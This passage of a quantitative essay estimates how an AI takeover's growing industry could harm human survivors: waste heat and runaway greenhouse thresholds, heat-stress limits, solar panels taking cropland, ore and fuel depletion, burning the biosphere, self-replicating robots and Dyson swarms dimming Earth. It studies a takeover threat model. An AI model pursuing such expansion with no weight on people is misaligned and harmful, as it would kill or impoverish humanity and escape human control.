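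Goldblatt and Watson argue that carbon dioxide almost certainly cannot cause a runaway greenhouse. They were answering the climate scientist James Hansen, who had called it "a dead certainty" if people burned all the fossil fuels, tar sands and tar shale. Carbon dioxide warms the surface but doesn't increase the total energy that the planet has to radiate away. Waste heat does, so a large enough industry could cause a runaway greenhouse even though burning every fossil fuel probably couldn't. Over the whole planet, the gap between 240 and 300 watts per square metre is about 1,500 times present energy use.

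That simple calculation treats the whole atmosphere as saturated with water. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) uses a three-dimensional model, in which air rises near the equator, loses its moisture as rain and sinks over the subtropics, keeping the air there dry. These dry regions let out more heat than a saturated atmosphere could. Changes in the clouds have the opposite effect, because the clouds form higher up and trap more heat. In this model the runaway begins when average sunlight rises from 341 to 375 watts per square metre, or by 10%. The stratosphere stays cold and dry until then, so Earth would not go through a moist greenhouse stage first.

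Other models give a higher limit. *Venus as an Analog for Hot Earths* (2018) cites a study by Wolf and Toon, who found stable climates with up to 21% more sunlight and average temperatures of up to 95 °C. *Inner Edge of Habitable Zones for Earth-sized Planets* (2019) puts the limit at about 30% more sunlight for planets with plenty of surface water. A 10% increase is equivalent to about 600 times present energy use, and a 30% increase to about 1,800 times. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would grow from the first level to the second in about 19 months.

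| Threshold | By the formula alone | With feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C of warming: possible ecological collapse | 10 PW (520 times today) | 4 PW (200 times) |
| 12 °C: heat stress over large parts of Earth | 22 PW (1,100 times) | 10 PW (490 times) |
| Average of 50 °C: too hot for most land plants | 71 PW (3,500 times) | 20 PW (1,000 times) |
| Average of 57 °C: moist greenhouse | 88 PW (4,400 times) | 21 PW (1,050 times) |
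| Runaway greenhouse | never | 12 to 36 PW (600 to 1,800 times) |

The warming figures in the right-hand column come from Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model. If Leconte and colleagues are correct, the runaway would begin before Earth reached an average temperature of 50 °C. The formula never produces a runaway because it always gives a temperature at which the planet can shed the extra heat, so Balbi and Lingam's figure of 88 petawatts for a moist greenhouse is much too high.

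### Limits of the human body

People overheat long before the plants do. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat and, in hot weather, loses most of it by sweating. The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool a surface to. Skin is normally about 35 °C, so sweating no longer cools the body once the wet-bulb temperature reaches 35 °C.

Sherwood and Huber proposed in 2010 that nobody could survive six hours of this without another way to cool down. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, such conditions occurred somewhere every year in their climate model only after 5 to 7 °C of global warming. In later, more complete models, they occur occasionally around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia after 3 to 4 °C. Waste heat would cause that much warming at roughly 100 to 135 times present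 energy use.

The figure of 35 °C applies to a healthy adult of average size who is fully used to the heat, wears nothing and doesn't move, according to *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate*. For *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (2025), Meade, O'Connor and colleagues had a dozen volunteers sit in a chamber at 42 °C while the humidity slowly rose, and after several hours the volunteers' body temperatures began to climb, as Grist's *The world is heating up. How much can our bodies handle?* describes. The experiment confirmed that people lose control of their temperature sooner than scientists had thought, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reports that some chamber studies of light activity put the limit at a wet-bulb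 temperature of about 30 or 31 °C.

Dry heat can be dangerous at an even lower wet-bulb temperature. In *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024) used a model of the body to find when a nearly inactive person could stay below a core temperature of about 38 °C for six hours. The limit was an air temperature of 34 °C at 95% humidity and 50 °C at 5% humidity. The latter corresponds to a wet-bulb temperature of only about 21 °C, but air that hot heats the body directly, and the rate at which a person can sweat is limited. Age lowers the limits further. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates that young adults can survive wet-bulb temperatures of 26 to 34 °C, depending on the conditions, and older adults 22 to 34 °C.

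Estimates of the limit vary between models. In a comparison published with *HomoTherm*, a program that simulates heat exchange in humans, three of four models put the limit above 37 °C for someone who could sweat without restriction. People also often live through conditions that are deadly according to the stricter models. *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring*, from the Australian National University, describes six past heatwaves that passed the limits of survival. Most killed at least 1,000 people, but far more in the same places survived, presumably because they found shade, water or a cooler room. The limits therefore show where exposure kills, and a population with shelter can live somewhat beyond them. Survivors of a takeover might have caves and cellars but no air conditioning, and they would have to go out to farm, which makes the body produce several times as much heat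 as resting does.

These disagreements matter less if industry is growing fast. If the true limit is 31 °C rather than 35 °C, and wet-bulb temperatures rise about as fast as the global average, the heat stress expected after 12 °C of warming would arrive after 8 °C. Energy use would then be about 270 times its present level instead of 490, which is less than one doubling earlier.

Where the machines are could matter more than the global average of waste heat, which is only 3.9 watts per square metre at 100 times present energy use. If the AI put all its industry on a tenth of Earth's land, the heat there would be about 130 watts per square metre, more than half the average sunlight at a sunny site. People living nearby could be in danger even if the rest of the planet warmed by only a few degrees.

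### Which kinds of power add heat

So far, every watt the industry uses has been counted as a watt of extra heat. That is correct for coal, oil, gas, nuclear fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. It is also correct for solar power beamed down from space, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth.

Sunlight that falls on the ground is different, since most of it becomes heat whether or not a solar panel catches it first. A panel adds heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected. For panels that absorb a total power P and have an albedo of Aₛ, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

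Qₛ = P × (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

A perfectly black panel on a planet with an albedo of 0.3 adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it absorbs. This figure counts all the absorbed light as useful power, but real panels convert perhaps a quarter of it to electricity. The extra heat per watt of electricity also depends on how bright the ground was before the panels covered it.

Ground-based solar power is also limited by land. Binder's solar film would cover all of Earth's land at 6 petawatts, which is below even the lowest estimate for a runaway greenhouse. An industry that relied on it would ruin the survivors by taking their land before it could kill them with heat.

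Fossil fuels would run out too. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the energy in all coal, oil and gas deposits at about 640,000 exajoules, including those not yet profitable to extract. That would supply a steady 10 petawatts for two years. At the same rate, the known uranium would last less than a week in ordinary reactors, or perhaps a year or two in reactors that make their own fuel. Burning fossil fuels would do much more harm through carbon dioxide than through heat.

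Fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater, however, would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to supply 100 petawatts for five million years. An AI would therefore probably need fusion or power from space to keep the planet above the higher thresholds for long.

### How quickly the warming would arrive

Earth would reach these temperatures only after the oceans had warmed. Warming the top 100 metres by 1 °C takes about 1.5 × 10²³ joules, which a 10-petawatt industry gives off in five or six months. Warming the whole ocean by 1 °C takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, or 18 years of the same output. These are minimum times, because they assume that none of the heat escapes to space.

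The surface follows the upper layer of the ocean, so a simple model of that layer gives a rough idea of the delay:

C × dT/dt = Q − λT

T is now the warming so far. C is the heat needed to warm the layer by 1 °C, about 290 million joules per square metre of Earth's surface. λ is the extra heat that the planet radiates for each degree of warming, about 1.4 watts per square metre in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's results for moderate warming. If Q grows at a steady rate r, the warming settles into step with it at

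T = Q/(λ + rC)

If waste heat doubles every 30 years, rC is about 0.2, and the planet has already warmed by nearly 90% of what its current waste heat will eventually cause. If waste heat doubles every year, rC is about 6.3, and the planet has warmed by less than a fifth of that eventual amount.

If an industry doubled every year until it reached 10 petawatts, enough to eventually warm Earth by 12 °C, the sea surface would be only about 2.5 °C warmer at that point. If the industry kept growing, the warming would reach 12 °C a little over two years later, but by then its power would be about 47 petawatts, well above every estimate of what would trigger a runaway greenhouse. The delay would give the survivors a couple of extra years, but the temperatures during that time would lead them to underestimate the danger.

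The model treats the whole surface as ocean. Land warms faster, and the entire atmosphere has so little heat capacity that 10 petawatts could warm it by 1 °C in about six days if all the heat stayed in the air. Inland survivors would therefore notice the change earlier than calculated. However, some heat would sink below 100 metres, which would slow the warming of the sea surface.

### A claim of six and a half years

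In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), Zhu and Zhu argue that waste heat from computing will run up against the planet's limited ability to shed it. In the sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), they predict that heat from human activity will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and that rapid growth in AI could shorten that to four or five.

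Zhu and Zhu say that Earth is 0.3 °C away from 1.5 °C of warming, the limit named in international climate agreements. They multiply this by the heat needed to warm the climate system by 1 °C, 4.76 × 10²³ joules, to get a margin of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth currently takes in 1.36 watts per square metre more than it gives out, which adds up to 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the margin would be used up in 6.5 years.

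Nearly all of the imbalance is sunlight whose energy greenhouse gases keep from escaping, so it is a mistake to call the whole imbalance waste heat. Present energy use supplies 0.04 of the 1.36 watts per square metre, or about 3%, and AI accounts for a small part of that. At that rate, filling the margin would take about 225 years even if all the heat stayed on Earth. It wouldn't all stay, because the surface radiates more as it warms. A steady 0.04 watts per square metre would raise the temperature by only about 0.03 °C, however long it went on. Zhu and Zhu describe AI's heat as a minor factor today and carbon emissions as the main cause of the imbalance.

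The threshold is also much milder than their references to ecosystem collapse suggest. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) repeats the figure and states that it is the margin before 1.5 °C of warming. Earth could radiate at least another 40 watts per square metre, about 1,000 times present energy use, before reaching the limit for a saturated atmosphere, so the first paper is wrong that the planet's ability to shed heat is "near maximum capacity".

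Zhu and Zhu are right that solar and wind power add little heat while fossil and nuclear power add a lot. Their calculation would also apply to a much larger industry. At about 35 times present energy use, machines alone would give off 1.36 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. An AI that doubled its industry every year would reach that level in just over five years.

### What boiling the oceans would take

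Writers on AI takeover often mention boiling the oceans, as Redwood Research does in its notes on fatalities. Literally boiling them would be much harder than making the planet unlivable.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate what they call the Kelvin limit, the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C. A commentary on their work, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), reports that energy use growing by 15% a year would reach it in 67 years, and that people would be dead long before then. The limit corresponds to about 22,000 times present energy use, but Nachtrieb and Smith leave out both the greenhouse effect and the feedbacks. Starting from Earth's real surface temperature of 288 K, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 11,000 times present use, and the climate models suggest that a runaway would begin much earlier, at 600 to 1,800 times.

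The oceans wouldn't boil at 100 °C. As Goldblatt and Watson explain, water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air above it. Vapour from the evaporating sea would add to the weight of the atmosphere, so the boiling point would keep rising. Some liquid ocean would remain until the surface reached 374 °C, above which liquid water and steam are no longer distinct.

Evaporating the oceans would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules. An industry using 100 petawatts, 5,000 times present energy use, would need nearly 1,300 years to supply that energy if all its heat went into the sea. But the planet would also be radiating close to 300 watts per square metre to space, leaving only about three-quarters as much power to heat the water, so evaporation would take about 1,700 years. An industry only slightly above the runaway threshold would need tens of thousands of years.

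In theory, continued doubling would shorten this. An industry that doubled every year would have given off 4 × 10²⁷ joules after about 22 years, but by then it would be using more than four million times as much power as the world does today. Each square metre of Earth would have to radiate over 170,000 watts, which would require a temperature of more than 1,000 °C even with no greenhouse effect. Steel would soften at that temperature, and computer chips would have failed long before it was reached. To boil the oceans dry, an AI would have to cap its growth at a level its machines could withstand, then keep them running in hot, high-pressure steam for centuries. Only a few years at a tenth of that 100 petawatts would put survivors in mortal danger over much of the planet.

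## Land, soil, living matter and minerals taken for industry

An industry powered by sunlight collected on the ground adds much less heat than one powered by fusion, but it takes up far more land. As it grows, it also uses up ore, fuel, soil and water, and clears away whatever lives where it builds.

### Land under solar panels

Binder's solar film would supply about 6 petawatts, or 300 times present energy use, if it produced 40 watts per square metre and covered all of Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land.

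Ordinary solar farms need more room because they leave gaps between rows to prevent shading. *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) updated the estimates of how much land US solar farms occupy. The new benchmarks, reported in pv magazine's *More solar per acre* (2022), are 0.87 megawatts of peak capacity per hectare for fixed panels and 0.59 for panels that turn to follow the Sun. Over a year, fixed panels average about a seventh of their peak output and tracking panels about a fifth, so either kind of farm yields roughly 12 watts per square metre of land.

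| Power | Compared with present energy use | Land under Binder's film | Land under ordinary solar farms | Time to reach it, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 5 times | 2.5 million km² (1.7% of all land) | 8 million km² (6%) | 2.3 years |
| 1 PW | 50 times | 25 million km² (17%) | 83 million km² (56%) | 5.6 years |
| 6 PW | 300 times | all land | more than three times all land | 8.2 years |

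Binder's 6 petawatts is generous because he treats even Antarctica as a sunny site. His energy budget implies that storing power overnight and sending it 1,000 kilometres takes about 1.5 times as much film for each watt delivered. With those losses, film covering all the land on Earth would deliver about 4 petawatts.

SIAT's *Global 10m Resolution PV Power Plant Dataset (2019-2025)*, a set of satellite maps from a research institute in Shenzhen, shows large solar plants growing from 8,432 square kilometres in 2019 to 16,289 in 2025. They still cover only about 0.01% of the world's land, but about 13 more doublings would cover all of it.

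Farmland would probably be among the first land the AI took, because it is flat, already cleared and usually close to roads and power lines. Solar developers already use it. *Global Land‐Water Competition and Synergy Between Solar Energy and Agriculture* (Curioni et al., 2025) links 13 to 16% of the world's ground-mounted solar plants to a loss of cropland. The distance between panels and factories matters too. Binder's design with batteries takes about four days to generate the energy used to make it if the factories are next to the panels, ten days if they are 1,000 kilometres away and 28 days at 3,000 kilometres. A German factory would therefore do better with panels in a neighbouring field than in the Sahara, even though northern Europe gets only about half as much sunlight.

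Once the AI was building new factories, it could also put them in the desert. Deserts and other barren ground cover about 28 million square kilometres, enough for about 1.1 petawatts of film, while crops cover about 16 million. If the AI took cropland first, the survivors would lose all of it at 640 terawatts, five doublings from today. If it took cropland last, they would keep most of it until nearly 5 petawatts, about eight doublings from today. With a doubling every year, taking cropland last would therefore delay its loss by only three years.

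Plants are also an inefficient use of land for industry. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) estimates that the world's plants store energy at a rate of about 100 terawatts. Binder's film would collect as much from 1.7% of the land.

Crops and solar panels can share a field. Curioni and colleagues modelled how 22 unirrigated crops respond to shade and found that 22 to 35% of the world's rain-fed harvested area would keep its yields under spaced panels. But spacing the panels takes more land, and holding them above the crops takes steel. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do either, and Binder's film lies flat on the soil, leaving no room for crops.

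Solar panels could also float on the ocean. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calculates that covering 2% of the oceans would supply 3.6 petawatts. This assumes 500 watts of sunlight per square metre, which is more than reaches the sea on average, and counts all of it as power. At the film's 40 watts per square metre, the same area would supply about 0.3 petawatts. Covering the whole ocean with film would supply 14 petawatts, if the film could survive the waves. Nuclear plants need far less space than any of these options, but their waste heat would again be a problem.

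### Darker ground and shifting rain

Balbi and Lingam also write the extra heat from dark solar panels, averaged over the planet, in terms of the area the panels cover:

Qₛ = (S/4) × f × (A − Aₛ)

Here f is the share of Earth's surface covered by panels, while A and Aₛ are again the albedos of the planet and the panels. If panels with an albedo of 0.1 covered all the land, which is 29% of the surface, the extra heat would be 340 × 0.29 × 0.2, or about 20 watts per square metre.

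That is too high, because clouds and air account for roughly three-quarters of the planet's albedo, and panels can't absorb light that never reaches the ground. A better estimate uses the 200 watts per square metre that reach a sunny site and the albedo of the ground itself, about 0.2 for crops and grass. The extra heat is then 200 × 0.29 × 0.1, or about 6 watts per square metre. This is still twice what greenhouse gases trap today, and with feedbacks it would eventually warm Earth by about 4 °C.

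The extra heat from solar panels depends heavily on what they cover. Each watt of electricity comes with about half a watt of extra heat on farmland, almost none over dark forest, and about 1.25 watts over bright sand with an albedo of 0.35. Panels therefore warm the climate most in deserts, the land survivors could most easily spare.

Small changes in albedo matter when they cover a large area. Marston and Ibarra (2025), in *Removing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Using Large Land Or Ocean Areas*, examined plans to absorb carbon dioxide by spreading crushed rock over land. They found that changing albedo by a few parts per thousand can affect the climate as much as removing 10 tons of carbon per hectare. Solar panels on farmland would change albedo by about a hundred parts per thousand.

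Solar fields would also change rainfall. Western Sydney University's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* describes a 2018 simulation in which panels covered a fifth of the Sahara. The dark panels heated the air, which rose and drew in moist air from the sea. More rain fell, plants spread, and the darker vegetation absorbed more sunlight. With Binder's film, a fifth of the Sahara would supply about 70 terawatts, so an industry could cover that much land within two doublings.

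People in the Sahara might welcome the extra rain, but other regions would get less. Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* that such farms would cause droughts and forest damage in the Amazon, and would melt Arctic sea ice by sending more heat towards the poles. Average warming would be small, because darkening a fifth of the Sahara adds only about 0.2 watts per square metre over the whole planet, enough for 0.1 or 0.2 °C. Solar panels on one continent could therefore make survivors' harvests fail on another long before global temperatures became alarming.

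### Metals and falling ore grades

Binder also calculates how much metal his solar power system, including its batteries and power lines, would need. The table compares some of his figures with reserves (known ore that miners could extract profitably today) and resources (which also include poorer and less certain deposits).

| Metal, in millions of tons | Needed for 1 PW | Needed for 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
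|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 27,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Copper | 884 | 5,270 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 259 | 1,550 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Lead | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Tin | 12 | 74 | 6 | not given |

The film's light-absorbing layers contain iodine and caesium, and demand for each would exceed its reserves at only about 100 terawatts. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

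His own table does not support his claim that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land. The table shows that 1 petawatt would use 90% of the reserves with only a sixth of the land covered, and 1.7 petawatts would exhaust the listed resources. The claim holds only if the AI can also mine undiscovered deposits, which might raise the total to five or six billion tons. The system is also designed to last a year, so even an industry that had stopped growing would have to recycle nearly all its copper.

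Copper would become harder to extract before it ran out. Ore held about 2% copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each ton of metal. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would be mining ore with 0.15% copper, using 3.3 times as much mining equipment per ton of copper as today.

At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and freeing them means breaking down the rock chemically, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Geologists call this the mineralogical barrier. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier because they are major ingredients of the crust.

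None of this would slow the AI for long. Binder calculates that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the economy's growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and an aluminium wire that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect better mining to supply enough copper for 100 times present energy use, and doubt that material shortages would limit industrial growth much. The shortage would mainly affect whoever came afterwards with simpler tools.

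### Coal, oil and gas

Nachtrieb and Smith list the energy in each remaining fuel. Dividing by a steady rate of use shows how long it would last.

| Fuel | Energy left | At 100 TW | At 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 EJ | 183 years | 18 years |
| Oil | 33,400 EJ | 11 years | 1 year |
| Natural gas | 27,400 EJ | 9 years | 10 months |
| Uranium, in ordinary reactors | 5,600 EJ | 21 months | 2 months |

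The coal figure is about 20 times the proved reserves that mining companies list, and most of that coal may be too deep or too thinly spread to be worth digging up. The oil figure is about four times Binder's estimate of 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels.

Binder expects oil to run short first. Building enough factories and equipment to double the economy would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil, and growing it fivefold would take more than exists. Gas could support an economy about eight to ten times today's size. In his model of the first few years, energy production quadruples in less than seven years, so the oil might be nearly gone within a decade of the takeover. The AI could turn coal into liquid fuel or switch to electricity.

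An industry that doubled every year and burned only fossil fuels would take about nine and a half years to use up everything on Nachtrieb and Smith's list except the uranium. By then it would be using 14 petawatts, more than twice what solar film covering all the land could supply.

### Soil and fresh water

People dig up about 80 billion tons of rock, sand, ore and fuel a year. At 50 times that rate, the material would cover all the world's land about a centimetre deep every year. If it came from pits 100 metres deep, the pits would take up 16,000 square kilometres a year, far less than the 25 million square kilometres of solar film needed for a petawatt. Mines would harm survivors mostly through what they release, such as acid water and crushed waste rock. Producing a ton of copper already leaves behind about 200 tons of rock.

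Solar film kills plants by blocking their light but leaves the soil in place. Levelling ground for factories displaces the soil, and a centimetre of topsoil takes a century or more to form. Old film could also poison the soil. By Binder's figures, each square metre of film contains about 2.4 grams of lead. If a year's film broke up where it lay, it would add about 18 milligrams of lead to each kilogram of soil in the top 10 centimetres. After ten years of this, the soil would reach about 200 milligrams per kilogram, the level at which US regulators start to investigate lead in residential soil. Lead is scarce enough at this scale that the AI would probably collect the old film to recover the metal, but it might leave plenty behind.

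Industrial cooling could take fresh water that survivors need. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so an industry that got rid of a petawatt of heat this way would evaporate about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water a year. That is a third of the flow of all the world's rivers and more than three times what people now withdraw for all uses. The water would return as rain, but not necessarily on farmland. The AI could avoid the problem by cooling with seawater or air, and it probably would use seawater near coasts.

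### What a later human industry would find

If the AI's industry stopped or left, people trying to rebuild would find the best ores gone. *The Physics of Sustainability* points out that industry uses the concentrated energy in fossil fuels to refine raw materials to high purity. *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) adds that anyone relying on sunlight can gather scattered materials only at a limited rate. On this view, an industrial society that has lost its concentrated deposits can't simply start again.

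Survivors may be able to get their metals from scrap. Nearly all of the 800 million tons of copper ever mined is still in buildings and equipment, about 100 kilograms for each person alive today. A copper pipe is almost pure metal, whereas a ton of ore holds about five kilograms of copper. The remains of one large city could supply a few million survivors with metal for generations.

But scrap would be just as useful to the AI. One petawatt of Binder's solar system needs more copper than people have ever mined, and as ore grades fell, cities would become the richest copper deposits on Earth. Survivors could also salvage the AI's own ruins. Each hectare of his solar field has about 235 kilograms of copper in a single converter and its cables, which a person with hand tools could recover. The tin in the film would be much harder to recover, because it lies in two layers, each about 30 millionths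 of a millimetre thick.

Burned fuel, unlike metal, can't be recovered as scrap. The coal that remained would mostly be deep underground, where mining is far less productive. A surface mine in the western United States produces 29 tons per hour of work, compared with 2.4 in an underground mine in the Appalachians. More than half of China's remaining coal lies over a kilometre down and can't be mined without powerful pumps and ventilation. The loss of easily mined fuel could therefore hold back a new industry more than the loss of ore.

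### Living matter as fuel

An AI might also use living things as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere because it contains more energy than the AI would use to collect it, and that the AI could collect sunlight as well. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years.

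His memory is about right. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimates that a square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter with 100 megajoules of usable energy, while a day's visible sunlight brings at most 10 megajoules. A power station could turn the 100 megajoules into perhaps 40 megajoules of electricity, which Binder's film would produce in 11 or 12 days. Moving the material 1,000 kilometres would use only about 3% of its energy, so it would be worth collecting.

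But an AI can burn a forest only once. At 100 megajoules per square metre, burning everything living on land would meet present energy use for 24 years, or power a one-petawatt industry for six months. The coal on Nachtrieb and Smith's list holds nearly 40 times as much energy and lies in thick seams. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's post, accepts that burning the biosphere would let an AI develop slightly faster but calls the gain a rounding error. He is right that the gain would be small for an AI with access to coal, but Soares's argument doesn't depend on a large gain, because an AI that gives people no weight would take even a small one.

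### Machines that eat the biosphere

Freitas investigated a more extreme possibility, in which microscopic robots turn living things into copies of themselves. Eric Drexler had described this danger in *Engines of Creation*, and it became known as "gray goo". Freitas calls it ecophagy, the eating of the environment. Living matter would suit such robots because it provides both energy and carbon. It is about 23% carbon by weight, while the rocks of the crust are 0.03% carbon and contain almost no usable energy.

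He estimates that the simplest such robot would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of one robot could use up the biosphere's carbon in about two hours. Drifting on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to spread around the world, but releasing them at 10,000 sites would cut this to six hours. Scarce elements would slow some designs. A shortage of sulphur alone might make copying up to 41 times slower.

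Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robot releases 100 megajoules of heat. To keep the warming to about 4 °C, the robots would have to take 20 months over their final doubling. If they let Earth reach the boiling point of water, that doubling would take about 12 days. Chemistry a thousand times more efficient would cut the 12 days to less than 20 minutes, but he knew of no design that could achieve that efficiency.

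The 20 months look too long, because Freitas multiplies the 100 megajoules by all five trillion tons of living matter, though he says no more than 23% of it could become robots. Counting only the robots' mass shortens the time to between four and five months. The greenhouse effect, which he leaves out of the main calculation, would lengthen that by about 40%, to roughly half a year. The robots would give off about 7 petawatts throughout, 350 times present energy use.

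Robots that consumed living matter slowly enough might never use it all up, because plants would grow back. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

He also considers robots that don't depend on living matter for food:

- "Gray dust" would float in the air, building itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen and running on sunlight. If it were released all over the world, it could grow from almost nothing to a layer whose combined shadow equalled Earth's area in about two days. The shadows would overlap, so roughly a third of the direct sunlight would still get through. In still air the particles would take 16 years to fall 10 kilometres, though rain would bring many of them down much sooner.
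- "Gray lichens" would eat rock and run on sunlight. Freitas works out that they could collect about 6 petawatts from all the world's land, the same as Binder's film. In 2.6 years they would equal the mass of all living things, having converted the top centimetre of the continents.
- "Gray plankton" would feed on methane frozen into the seabed, which contains about ten times as much carbon as the biosphere, and could later come ashore.

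Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would catch all of these early enough for defensive robots to stop them. That wouldn't protect survivors after a takeover, because the AI would control any defences. Even then, as he also cautions, robots that can digest every kind of living thing would be very hard to design, and nobody has built anything close. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, but as Binder notes, they can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure, so nothing like them could power an industry.

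An AI could also expand a long way without the biosphere's carbon. Covering all the land with Binder's film would take about 22 billion tons of carbon, 2% of what Freitas counts in living things, and coal, oil and gas could supply many times that amount. Forests and fields are more likely to die because panels take their land than because the AI uses them as material.

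## Solar collectors in space and the light that reaches Earth

An industry that had run out of land could get far more sunlight by leaving Earth. The Sun gives off 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times present energy use, and Earth intercepts less than a billionth of it. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilization might surround its star with collectors to catch the rest. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) recounts Dyson's later explanation that a solid shell would be "mechanically impossible" and that he meant a loose swarm of separate objects on their own orbits. This arrangement is now usually called a Dyson swarm.

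Dyson also expected astronomers to find these swarms by the infrared glow of their waste heat. A swarm around the Sun would change how much sunlight and waste heat reach Earth, and the effect would depend on whether the collectors were inside or outside Earth's orbit.

### A swarm inside Earth's orbit

Suppose a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun blocks all sunlight. Earth would go dark but would still receive heat, because the collectors have to emit as much energy as they absorb. If the swarm emits the Sun's whole output evenly in all directions, each square metre facing it at Earth's distance receives the same 1,361 watts as before, all of it infrared. The outside of the swarm would be at about 360 °C, too cool to glow visibly.

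Earth would still be colder than it is today. The greenhouse effect works because air lets sunlight in more easily than it lets infrared out, and the swarm's infrared would have as much trouble getting in as the ground's has getting out. The one-layer atmosphere that Balbi and Lingam used for waste heat gives a rough answer. If the air absorbs the same fraction of infrared in both directions, that fraction cancels out, leaving

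σT⁴ = S/4

Earth's average surface temperature would then be 278 K, or 5 °C, compared with 15 °C now. Earth would lose its greenhouse effect, but this would be partly offset because it reflects far less infrared than sunlight. The 10 °C drop would be about twice that of the last ice age, when Earth was about 5 °C colder than today. The air and the ground would also end up at about the same temperature, which would weaken evaporation and rain.

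For a partial swarm, let f be the share of sunlight it blocks. Let k be the infrared that reaches Earth, compared with what would reach it if the swarm radiated evenly. Then

τσT⁴ = (1 − A)(1 − f)S/4 + τfkS/4

where A is Earth's albedo for sunlight and τ is about 0.61, the value that gives today's temperature when f is zero. The table shows the results for k = 1, when the heat spreads evenly, and for k = 0, when all of it misses Earth.

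| Sunlight blocked | Doublings from present energy use | Average temperature if the heat spreads evenly | If the heat misses Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 15 °C | 14 °C |
| 10% | 41 | 14 °C | 7 °C |
| 50% | 43 | 10 °C | −31 °C |
| 100% | 44 | 5 °C | about −240 °C |

The temperatures do not include the effects of feedbacks. Those in the last column are too high for a partial swarm, because spreading ice would reflect more of the remaining sunlight. Ice matters less in the third column, because snow and ice absorb nearly all infrared.

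An AI might well send its heat away from Earth even without considering Earth. A flat radiator gives off most heat face-on and none edge-on, so a swarm whose radiators faced north and south, out of the plane of the planets, would leave Earth dark and cold. With only heat from Earth's interior to warm it, the surface would fall to about −240 °C, and the air would freeze. The AI might also send energy away for good, for instance by accelerating spacecraft. If a third of the Sun's output left that way and the rest spread evenly in all directions, Earth's average temperature would be about −22 °C.

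A swarm needn't block all the light it has the area to block, because its collectors might shade each other. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) compares the two extremes. Collectors that never overlap can block everything once their total area equals that of a sphere at their distance. If they overlap at random, the share blocked is

1 − e^(−a)

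where a is the total collecting area divided by the area of the sphere. With a = 1, about 63% of the light is blocked and 37% gets through. Blocking 99% would take 4.6 times as much collecting area.

An industry that stayed on Earth would reach dangerous levels of waste heat after nine to eleven doublings, while a swarm near the Sun would need about 37 to block even 1% of sunlight. If the AI doubled its industry every year, the dangerous waste heat would come more than 25 years before that much dimming. Dimming by a swarm would therefore be the first threat to the whole planet only if the AI moved most of its growth into space early.

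A collector directly between Earth and the Sun takes light bound for Earth, so taking 10% of Earth's sunlight would supply only 17 petawatts, less than ten doublings from today's power use. Satellites in low orbit would shade Earth whenever they crossed its day side. However, the best low orbits for solar power follow the line between day and night, where satellites stay in sunlight and their shadows mostly miss the planet. Satellites in much higher orbits would also rarely shade Earth. If the AI beamed the power down, Earth would get the energy back as waste heat, though not as light.

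### A swarm beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm farther from the Sun than Earth does not reduce daylight, but it adds heat. A complete black sphere of radius R, measured in astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), radiates 1,361/R² watts per square metre from its inner surface. This infrared reaches Earth from all directions, so every square metre of the planet receives that amount day and night.

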